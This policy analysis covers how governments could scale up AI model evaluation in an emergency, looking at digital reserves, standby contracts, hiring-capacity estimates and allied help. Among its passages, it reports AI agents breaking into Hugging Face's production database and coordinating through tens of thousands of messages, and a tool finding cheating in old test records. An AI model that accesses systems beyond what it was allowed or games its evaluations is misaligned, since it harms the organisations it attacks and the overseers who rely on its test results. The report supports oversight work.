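In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the president and Congress, recommended a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* sets out a plan in which members would work at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. The commission's vice chairman, Robert Work, described the schedule as two days a month plus 14 days in the summer, according to Federal News Network. He compared the corps to the National Guard and said the government would pay for members' education before they went to work for companies such as Google.

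This schedule suits steady part-time work better than emergencies. It would give agencies regular help with AI projects, and members would get to know the people they might later work with in a crisis. But NSCAI warned that part-time staff are no substitute for full-time employees.

The *National Digital Reserve Corps Act*, a 2021 U.S. House bill, would have reservists sign up for three years and serve at least 30 days in each. It would authorize $30 million and require the government to begin recruiting within a year of enactment. It would cap a reservist's pay at $10,000 a year, or about $333 a day for someone who served 30 days. Someone who served 130 days in a long crisis would earn at most about $77 a day.

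Two other clauses would cause trouble in an emergency. A reservist's appointment would end automatically after 130 days of federal work within a year, even if the crisis continued. Ordinary ethics rules let someone who unexpectedly passes 130 days keep the special status for the rest of that year. The bill would also bar anyone who had worked for the government for 130 of the previous 365 days, so an evaluator who had just left the American testing center would have to wait before serving.

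In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute proposed a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would also work at most 130 days a year. The institute suggests that Congress give the Department of War $100 million for a pilot, to cover pay and clearances, and that the department start a smaller pilot under existing law. At the top General Schedule salary of $197,200, 130 days' work costs about $98,600, so $100 million could pay about 1,000 reservists for the maximum time, before the cost of clearances. The $100 million is ten times the testing center's appropriation, but the institute wants the reserve to help the military adopt AI as well as test models.

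| Design | Status | Service | Size or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI's digital reserve | Proposal, 2021 | At least 38 days a year | No figure available |
| National Digital Reserve Corps | House bill, 2021 | At least 30 days a year for three years | $30 million |
| LawAI's AI reserve | Proposal, 2025 | Up to 130 days a year, with exercises about twice a year | No figure available |
| Tech Force Reserve | Proposal, 2026 | Up to 130 days a year | $100 million for a pilot |
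| Detachment 201 | Operating since 2025 | Part-time | Seven officers |
| Estonia's cyber reserve | Operating | When an incident severely disrupts a critical service | No count available |

### Reserves that already exist

In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, a unit of technology executives who serve part-time as senior advisers (U.S. Army, *Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025). The first four officers included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. Three more joined a year later (U.S. Army, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*, 2026). The Navy plans a similar scheme (Task & Purpose, *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*, 2026).

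The Army has cut the time it takes to bring in such recruits from more than 18 months to about six, which is still far too slow for someone who volunteers after a crisis begins. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that the first officers advised on munitions supply chains, drones and how to place software developers in combat units. None of this work seems to have involved testing frontier models. Detachment 201 is better evidence of how the government handles executives' conflicts of interest than of how many experts would join in an emergency.

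Estonia has a reserve that the government can use when a cyber incident severely disrupts a critical service and the affected organization can't cope alone. According to RIA, the state's information systems authority, the reserve's members come from RIA, other government IT agencies and the Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League, a volunteer military organization. Many members of the volunteer unit live abroad and take part online, according to the Estonian Defence League. AI evaluators could also do unclassified tests remotely, but they would have to travel to a secure building for tests involving state secrets.

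*The Estonian Defence League Act* (Riigi Teataja) allows the League to help with cybersecurity under the direction of a competent authority, on conditions set out in a government regulation. An American reserve would need equally clear rules, set in advance, about who is in charge, especially if the Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House all wanted its help.

Estonia called on the wider League in 2025, when its volunteers helped police protect energy infrastructure while the Baltic states disconnected from the electricity grid they shared with Russia, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Lithuania's equivalent organization screened travelers at the border. These cases show that volunteers will turn out, but the grid change was planned, and neither job required rare technical skills. The League also has about 18,000 members, according to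 the Estonian Defence League's *Defence League General info*, so it could find helpers more easily than a small corps of AI specialists could.

### Standby contracts

An agency can also pay a company or nonprofit to have experts ready. LawAI describes several ways to do this, all of which work best if the agency signs the contract before a crisis.

An expert on retainer stays on call and bills only for hours worked. The agency can arrange the expert's clearance and badge in advance, as it would for a reservist. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, already signs advance contracts for goods and services it may need.

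A crisis clause lets an agency move contractors from their normal work to an emergency. One expert told LawAI that many government contracts allow this, especially in intelligence. These contractors already have clearances and know the agency's systems, but few may know how to test a frontier model. Alliant 2, a large government contract that covers AI, seems to focus on modernizing agencies' IT.

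In a framework contract, an agency agrees on terms with several suppliers and orders work from them later. The contract usually takes several months or more to set up. The agency can then place an order within weeks, or one to two months at worst, according to experts LawAI interviewed. Competition for each order should keep prices down, but only a handful of suppliers may have the right people.

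| Arrangement | Likely wait once a crisis begins | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retainer | Days | Expert may be busy |
| Crisis clause | Days to weeks | Existing contractors may lack the skills |
| Framework contract | Weeks, up to two months | Few suitable suppliers |
| New contract | Months, sometimes up to two years | Choosing a supplier and clearing its staff |

The estimated waits for the retainer and the crisis clause assume that the staff already have clearances. An agency with no contract in place can cite "unusual and compelling urgency" to skip full competition, and a protest from a rival supplier then doesn't stop the work. This can speed up the choice of supplier, but it doesn't make clearances any faster.

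Contractors are generally exempt from the personal conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees. A researcher with a large shareholding might therefore prefer a contract to joining a reserve, but the shareholding would make their judgment of a model look suspect. The agency should write its own conflict-of-interest restrictions into the contract.

Contractors also can't give orders to federal employees or make the government's decisions. Agencies need enough experts of their own to judge contractors' advice. If the American testing center still has just over 20 staff, it could properly supervise only a few outside teams at once.

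### Could reservists come, and could they do the work?

 

In a serious AI incident, companies and the government would need the same experts at the same time. *"Analogue" And "Digital" Reserve Forces* points out that cyber specialists are often critical to their own organizations' security in a crisis. Doctors in a medical reserve face the same problem, because an epidemic fills their own hospitals too. Job protection only partly helps, since it guarantees that people can return to their jobs but doesn't make them willing to leave. The House bill would fine reservists who refused to serve. A reservist paid $10,000 a year who dropped out after the first of three years could owe $20,000 plus the cost of any training. A fine that size wouldn't matter much to a well-paid engineer, but it could discourage people from enrolling.

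A reserve would work better if it limited how many members came from any one employer and if employers agreed in advance whom they would release. If a crisis involved only one company's model, most other employers could probably spare a few people. Finding people would be harder during an attack on many companies at once. Estonia reduces the problem by including government IT staff, whom the state can reassign.

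Another objection is that skills and clearances lapse. Reservists who test models in their ordinary jobs should have more current skills than many government employees, and the government doesn't have to pay for that practice. They are more likely to forget how the government works, which is a reason for regular exercises. A contractor's clearance lapses after more than 24 months without access to classified information, but a yearly exercise that used some classified material would probably prevent this. C4ISRNET describes a proposal for a civilian cyber reserve of former government experts, whose agencies would maintain their clearances and give them credit toward a federal pension. Former evaluators would suit such a reserve well because they would also need less training.

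Reservists might also have to investigate their own employers. Detachment 201's officers must disclose their finances and stay out of matters that affect their financial interests. The officers can't take part in choosing suppliers, and lawyers review each task assigned to them. These rules can exclude people from the work they know best. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, told DefenseScoop that Palantir's Shyam Sankar can't work on AI programs as a reservist but has helped the Army manage its talent.

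OPM's draft website promised that members would never advise on matters tied to their employers. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, was skeptical of such arrangements and told The Washington Sun that "it has been tried, and it has been difficult". If a corps recruited mostly from the few frontier developers, conflicts of interest could disqualify many members in a single case, so it should include plenty of people from universities and nonprofits. If a developer's model caused the crisis, its engineers could still explain the model to investigators as company employees.

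Finally, Congress may cut the budget of a reserve that nobody uses. Regular work makes this less likely. NSCAI's reservists would help agencies for 38 days a year, even without a crisis. The House bill would require annual reports to Congress on agencies' requests and the results. For a testing team, reservists could check evaluations or build new tasks. But 38 days of routine work would leave only 92 of the 130 days for an emergency.

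Agencies might also treat a reserve as a reason not to hire permanent staff. Wolfram cites Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, who says a "band aid" of outside advisers isn't enough. Reservists work best alongside employees who already know the agency's tests and can give them useful work on the first day.

### How many of 200 reservists would report within a week?

The rates below are assumptions, because no activation rate is available for a comparable AI or cyber reserve. Each row shows how many of the original 200 remain after applying that row's rate.

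| Condition | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance still valid | 70%: 140 | 85%: 170 | 95%: 190 |
| No conflict of interest | 50%: 70 | 70%: 119 | 85%: about 162 |
| Able to come within a week | 30%: 21 | 50%: about 60 | 70%: 113 |

In the middle case, about 60 of the 200 people enrolled report within a week. If only half of those can test models and the rest specialize in areas such as hardware or data forensics, the government gets about 30 evaluators. To have 100 people across all specialties report within a week, it would have to enroll about 336.

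The calculation treats the three conditions as independent, which may be too pessimistic. The company at the center of a crisis is the least likely to release its staff, and those people would have conflicts of interest anyway. If everyone with a conflict were also unavailable, 85 people would report instead of 60. But a crisis that affected every major developer could lower both rates to their low-case values.

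Improving availability would help most. In the middle case, raising it by ten percentage points would add about 12 people, compared with eight or nine for the same improvement in conflicts and seven for clearances. Dropping the clearance requirement for unclassified tests would add about ten.

Pay would be a modest part of the cost. At the top General Schedule rate, pay for 200 people would be about $1.5 million a year for two five-day exercises, or about $5.8 million for NSCAI's 38 days. Neither figure includes clearances, travel or the program office. For a little more, the government could call all 200 members without warning once a year and count how many could start within a week, which would replace the guesses in the table with evidence.

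## How much capacity a crisis could produce

A team of 20 experienced evaluators that hired as fast as it could in an emergency would probably do slightly less testing after one month than before, and about 30 percent more after three months. A team of 100 could add over 70 percent within a year. These estimates come from a simple formula:

Working capacity = experienced staff + (each group of arrivals × its productivity) − supervision

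- Working capacity is the number of independent evaluators who would do the same amount of work on a given date.
- Experienced staff are the evaluators already in post when the crisis begins.
- A group of arrivals is everyone who started at the same time by the same route.
- Productivity is 0 for someone who contributes nothing yet and 1 for an independent evaluator.
- Supervision is the time experienced staff spend helping newcomers, counted in full-time posts.

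Suppose ten recruits join a team of 20. They produce nothing in their first month, and each takes up one day a week of an experienced colleague's time, which adds up to two full-time staff. Capacity falls to 20 + (10 × 0) − 2 = 18. Once the recruits can work at half speed, while still needing the same help, it rises to 20 + (10 × 0.5) − 2 = 23.

### Why recruits slow a team down at first

The fall to 18 is an example of Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project delays it further. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, stated the law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) and admitted that he was oversimplifying. Newcomers have to learn the job from colleagues, who do less of their own work while they teach. Everyone also has more people to coordinate with. Expanding a team from 20 people to 60 raises the number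 of possible pairs of colleagues from 190 to 1,770.

Coordination should be less of a problem for evaluators than for programmers, because evaluators can often run separate tests, while programmers have to make the parts of one program work together. The formula leaves coordination out, which probably makes the estimates for fast-growing teams too high. Evaluators may need closer supervision than programmers, though, because a badly designed test can produce a believable score instead of crashing, as a bad program often does.

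### What goes into the estimates

The table shows which inputs come from measurements. Most are assumptions, so the results are useful mainly for comparing one plan with another.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff at the start | 20 or 100 | Assumed, but close to counts for the American and British teams |
| First recruits under ordinary rules | Month 4 | Measured: the US average of 101 days, rounded up |
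| Recruits per month under ordinary rules | 3 | Measured: UK AISI's approximate net growth |
| First recruits under emergency rules | Month 1 | Assumed |
| Recruits per month under emergency rules | Up to 10 | Assumed |
| Time until a recruit is independent | 6 months | Assumed |
| Productivity before then | 0 for a month, then 0.5 | Assumed |
| Supervision per recruit | One day a week for 6 months | Assumed |
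| Most recruits in training at once | One per original staff member | Assumed |
| Reservists | 30, with productivity of 0.8 and half a day's supervision a week | Assumed |
| Length of reservists' service | 130 working days, about 6 months | Set by US rules |

Only the original staff supervise, because learning to judge other people's tests takes longer than learning to run one's own. The 30 reservists are the evaluators who would report from a corps of 200 in the middle case. They don't count toward the limit on recruits in training. The calculation assumes none of the original staff leave.

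Clearance times don't affect these results, because recruits can learn the job on unclassified tests while they wait for a clearance. They would affect classified tests, which only original staff and reservists who already had clearances could do in the first three months. A team also needs money and access to the AI models before it can begin testing, and the calculation assumes it has both from the first day.

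### Results for teams of 20 and 100

| Team | Rules | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ordinary | 20 | 20 | 33 | 69 |
| 20 | Emergency | 18 | 26 | 46 | 86 |
| 20 | Emergency, with a reserve | 39 | 47 | 46 | 86 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 113 | 149 |
| 100 | Emergency | 98 | 104 | 173 | 293 |
| 100 | Emergency, with a reserve | 119 | 125 | 173 | 293 |

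The reserve almost doubles the small team's capacity in the first month, when faster hiring slightly reduces it. By month 12 the reserve adds nothing because the reservists have left. In practice, some could return for a second year, and they could help train recruits while serving, so the table probably understates their value.

The figure of 293 is the least realistic. It requires 240 recruits in two years, and there may not be that many suitable people willing to join. The team would have 340 members and cost about $119 million a year at IFP's rate of $350,000 each.

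The next table changes one input at a time under emergency rules without a reserve, and shows capacity at month 12.

| Change | Team of 20 | Team of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 173 |
| Twice as many original staff | 92 | 273 |
| Twice as many recruits available | 46 | 230 |
| First recruits in month 4 instead of month 1 | 46 | 143 |
| Recruits independent after 3 months | 86 | 194 |
| Recruits independent after 12 months | 26 | 130 |
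| Two recruits in training per original staff member | 72 | 173 |

The number of experienced staff on the first day makes the biggest difference to both teams. A larger supply of recruits adds nothing to the small team's capacity by month 12, because it has nobody free to train them. If it took on 20 recruits in the first month instead of 10, its capacity would drop to 16.

Slower hiring doesn't change the small team's result at month 12 either, since by then the team would have trained one batch of 20 and started on another with or without the delay. But at month 9, the delay would leave the team with a capacity of 26 instead of 46.

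Money could matter more than any of these inputs. The American center's $10 million appropriation pays for at most 28 people. If Congress added nothing, a center with 20 evaluators could hire only eight more under any hiring rules.

### What governments added after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, and reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The actions of two governments over the following months illustrate the response to a serious incident that was not a national catastrophe.

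In Washington, politicians quickly agreed that the testing center needed more money. The day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that he wanted it to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have supported raising its budget to $100 million, FedScoop reported. OpenAI also asked policymakers to increase the center's funding. But on November 30, the Associated Press still put its budget at about $10 million a year.

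President Trump created a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names four leaders, all of whom already had senior government jobs. One is Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, who could help speed up hiring. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the appointment of an AI czar but said it was unclear what authority the czar would have, or whether the job included reviewing advanced models. The plan to move three of the testing center's senior officials to the White House wouldn't add any evaluators either.

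Britain's October Budget gave UK AISI another £120 million and set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security. At $1.33 to the pound, the unit's £40 million alone is more than five times the American center's annual appropriation, though Britain will probably spend it over several years.

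| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Testing center's budget unchanged | £120 million for UK AISI and £40 million for the new unit |
| New bodies | Super Intelligence Force | National Agentic Security Unit, AI Biosecurity Lab |
| Evaluators | No reported increase | No reported increase |

The attack does not fully explain the British funding. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says that the industry group had asked for more UK AISI funding in its Budget submission. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to security incidents involving both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Ministers also announced the package two days after governments and companies shut down websites because of flaws that AI had found in PHP, a common programming language. The £40 million unit is the clearest response to rogue agents.

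If UK AISI's spending per technical employee stays the same, the extra £120 million could pay for about 45 more technical staff for four years, or about 90 for two. But UK AISI had no open technical posts in November. If it advertised in January 2027 and hired at the average American speed, the first recruits would start around May and be able to work independently around November, 16 months after the attack.

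OpenAI and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, did most of the published technical investigation. Fortune reported that all three released their findings on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Neither government appears to have published a comparable investigation, though officials may have done classified work.

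### Would a worse crisis change the rules?

Optimists can reasonably say that 2026 was too mild a test. In a national emergency, a government could lift its pay limits, waive hiring procedures, call for volunteers and order developers to hand over their models. The United States already has some of these powers. For example, OPM can approve salaries of up to $253,100 for critical posts, and can create new exceptions to normal hiring without asking Congress.

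Higher pay and simpler procedures would bring in more people sooner. The emergency rows above already include this effect, and for a team of 20 it adds only six evaluators' worth of work by month 3. Higher pay could help more if it attracted people who had already tested frontier models, because they would need less training. It could also keep the original staff from leaving for AI companies during the crisis.

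Many people would probably volunteer, as scientists did in the Second World War. But their employers would need them too, and LawAI warns that agencies could compete for the same few people.

Compulsory access could make the most difference in the first weeks, since evaluators can't test a closed model they don't have. A government can order a company to hand over a model and its records, but it would still need the company's engineers to explain how the system worked, and reluctant engineers might explain very little. Britain hasn't made access compulsory. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the government's October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

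A delay by a developer might also give governments more time. The Associated Press reported that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. In six weeks, reservists could run several tests, but recruits who started after the announcement would barely have begun to contribute.

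Up-to-date skills are a stronger argument than cost for governments to rely on temporary experts. LawAI argues for temporary experts partly because keeping hundreds of specialists at market pay would be prohibitively expensive, but that depends on what a government is willing to spend. Matching OpenAI's salaries and shares for 300 evaluators would cost about $312 million a year. Britain's new AI security package comes to more than £415 million (about $552 million), though not all in one year.

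### Nonprofit and commercial evaluators

METR's investigation shows how much time a government can save by using an existing team. METR didn't have to recruit anyone through the civil service or wait for a new government office. But a nonprofit can't force a developer to hand over records or stop a release. Public employees still have to decide what to demand from the developer, compare the findings with any classified intelligence and recommend what the government should do.

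Commercial firms can build tests, though not necessarily quickly. The American center and Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025 and published their first test 20 months later, in October 2026. The test, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, and that the best reached about 67 percent.

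Models usually answered even when they identified a question's potential harmful uses, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. These results help in judging the models' safeguards, but they don't show how much a beginner could make using a model, because the test scores written answers rather than laboratory work.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied much of the expertise in building tests. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the company could repeat the process for other subjects, but that the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions. Scale has an interest in selling more tests, so an agency needs someone who can tell whether it should buy them. Officials should keep the questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them.

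### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months and can see its logs, code and unreleased models. If something went wrong, the evaluator would already know the developer's systems and have access to them, which could save weeks at the start of an investigation.

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is less demanding. It commits them to audits by an outside firm, internal checks and board reviews, according to CBS News. An auditor who visits occasionally is less likely to notice a problem early than someone who works there every day. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies complied.

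Embedded evaluators may become reluctant to criticize people they work with, especially if the company pays them or can end their contract. A government could reduce this risk by approving who gets the job, moving evaluators between companies and receiving their reports directly. Those tasks require public employees who understand the reports. Someone outside the company also has to decide whether a finding is serious enough to delay a release, because embedded evaluators have no authority to make that decision.

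### Help from allies

An allied institute can offer a trained team, which no emergency hiring plan can produce in a month. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening up UK AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He also offered its help to companies that want independent evaluations. A country with no testing team of its own could gain a great deal from UK AISI's help, since it would otherwise have nobody to supervise its first recruits.

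These offers don't increase the number of British evaluators. If a dangerous model appeared, Britain would want them for its own work at the same time as its allies did. The institute's help also depends on its access to American models. TechRadar reported that in September Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with British testers before American testing (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). By mid-October, after work with developers and the US government, UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Trump's request shows that access can become a diplomatic problem just when an ally needs the results.

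Each government still needs its own security-cleared staff to apply an ally's findings to its own hospitals, power grid and military systems. A government may also be unable to tell the foreign evaluators which weaknesses worry it most.

### AI systems that run evaluations

AI tools can run tests repeatedly and search records far faster than people can. A person spending one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. A tool could pick out suspicious passages in much less time, as a CAISI tool did when it searched old test records for cheating.

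If tools doubled the output of every experienced evaluator, a team of 20 could do the work of 40 on the first day. That is more than it could do after three months of emergency hiring, and about as much as it could do with 30 reservists after one month. The team would have no extra recruits to supervise, and it could also call up the reserve.

Doubling is an assumption, and it would be hard to achieve. If half of an evaluator's work consists of running tests and reading transcripts, a tool that did that half instantly would at most double the evaluator's output, because the other half would still take as long as before. If staff also spent a fifth of their original time checking the tool's work, output would rise by only about 43 percent, and the team of 20 would have a capacity of about 29.

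Skipping the checks would be risky, because the tool may make the same mistakes as the model it is testing, particularly if both come from the same developer. According to The Straits Times, UK AISI told Burnham in its November letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. An agency that relies on one AI system to evaluate another needs experienced evaluators to test whether it works by comparing its results with their own.

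They also have to choose which dangers to test for and decide whether a low score means the model is safe. If a team builds and checks its tools before a crisis, it can use them on the first day. Otherwise, it will have to take experienced people away from testing to build and check them, much as it would to train recruits.
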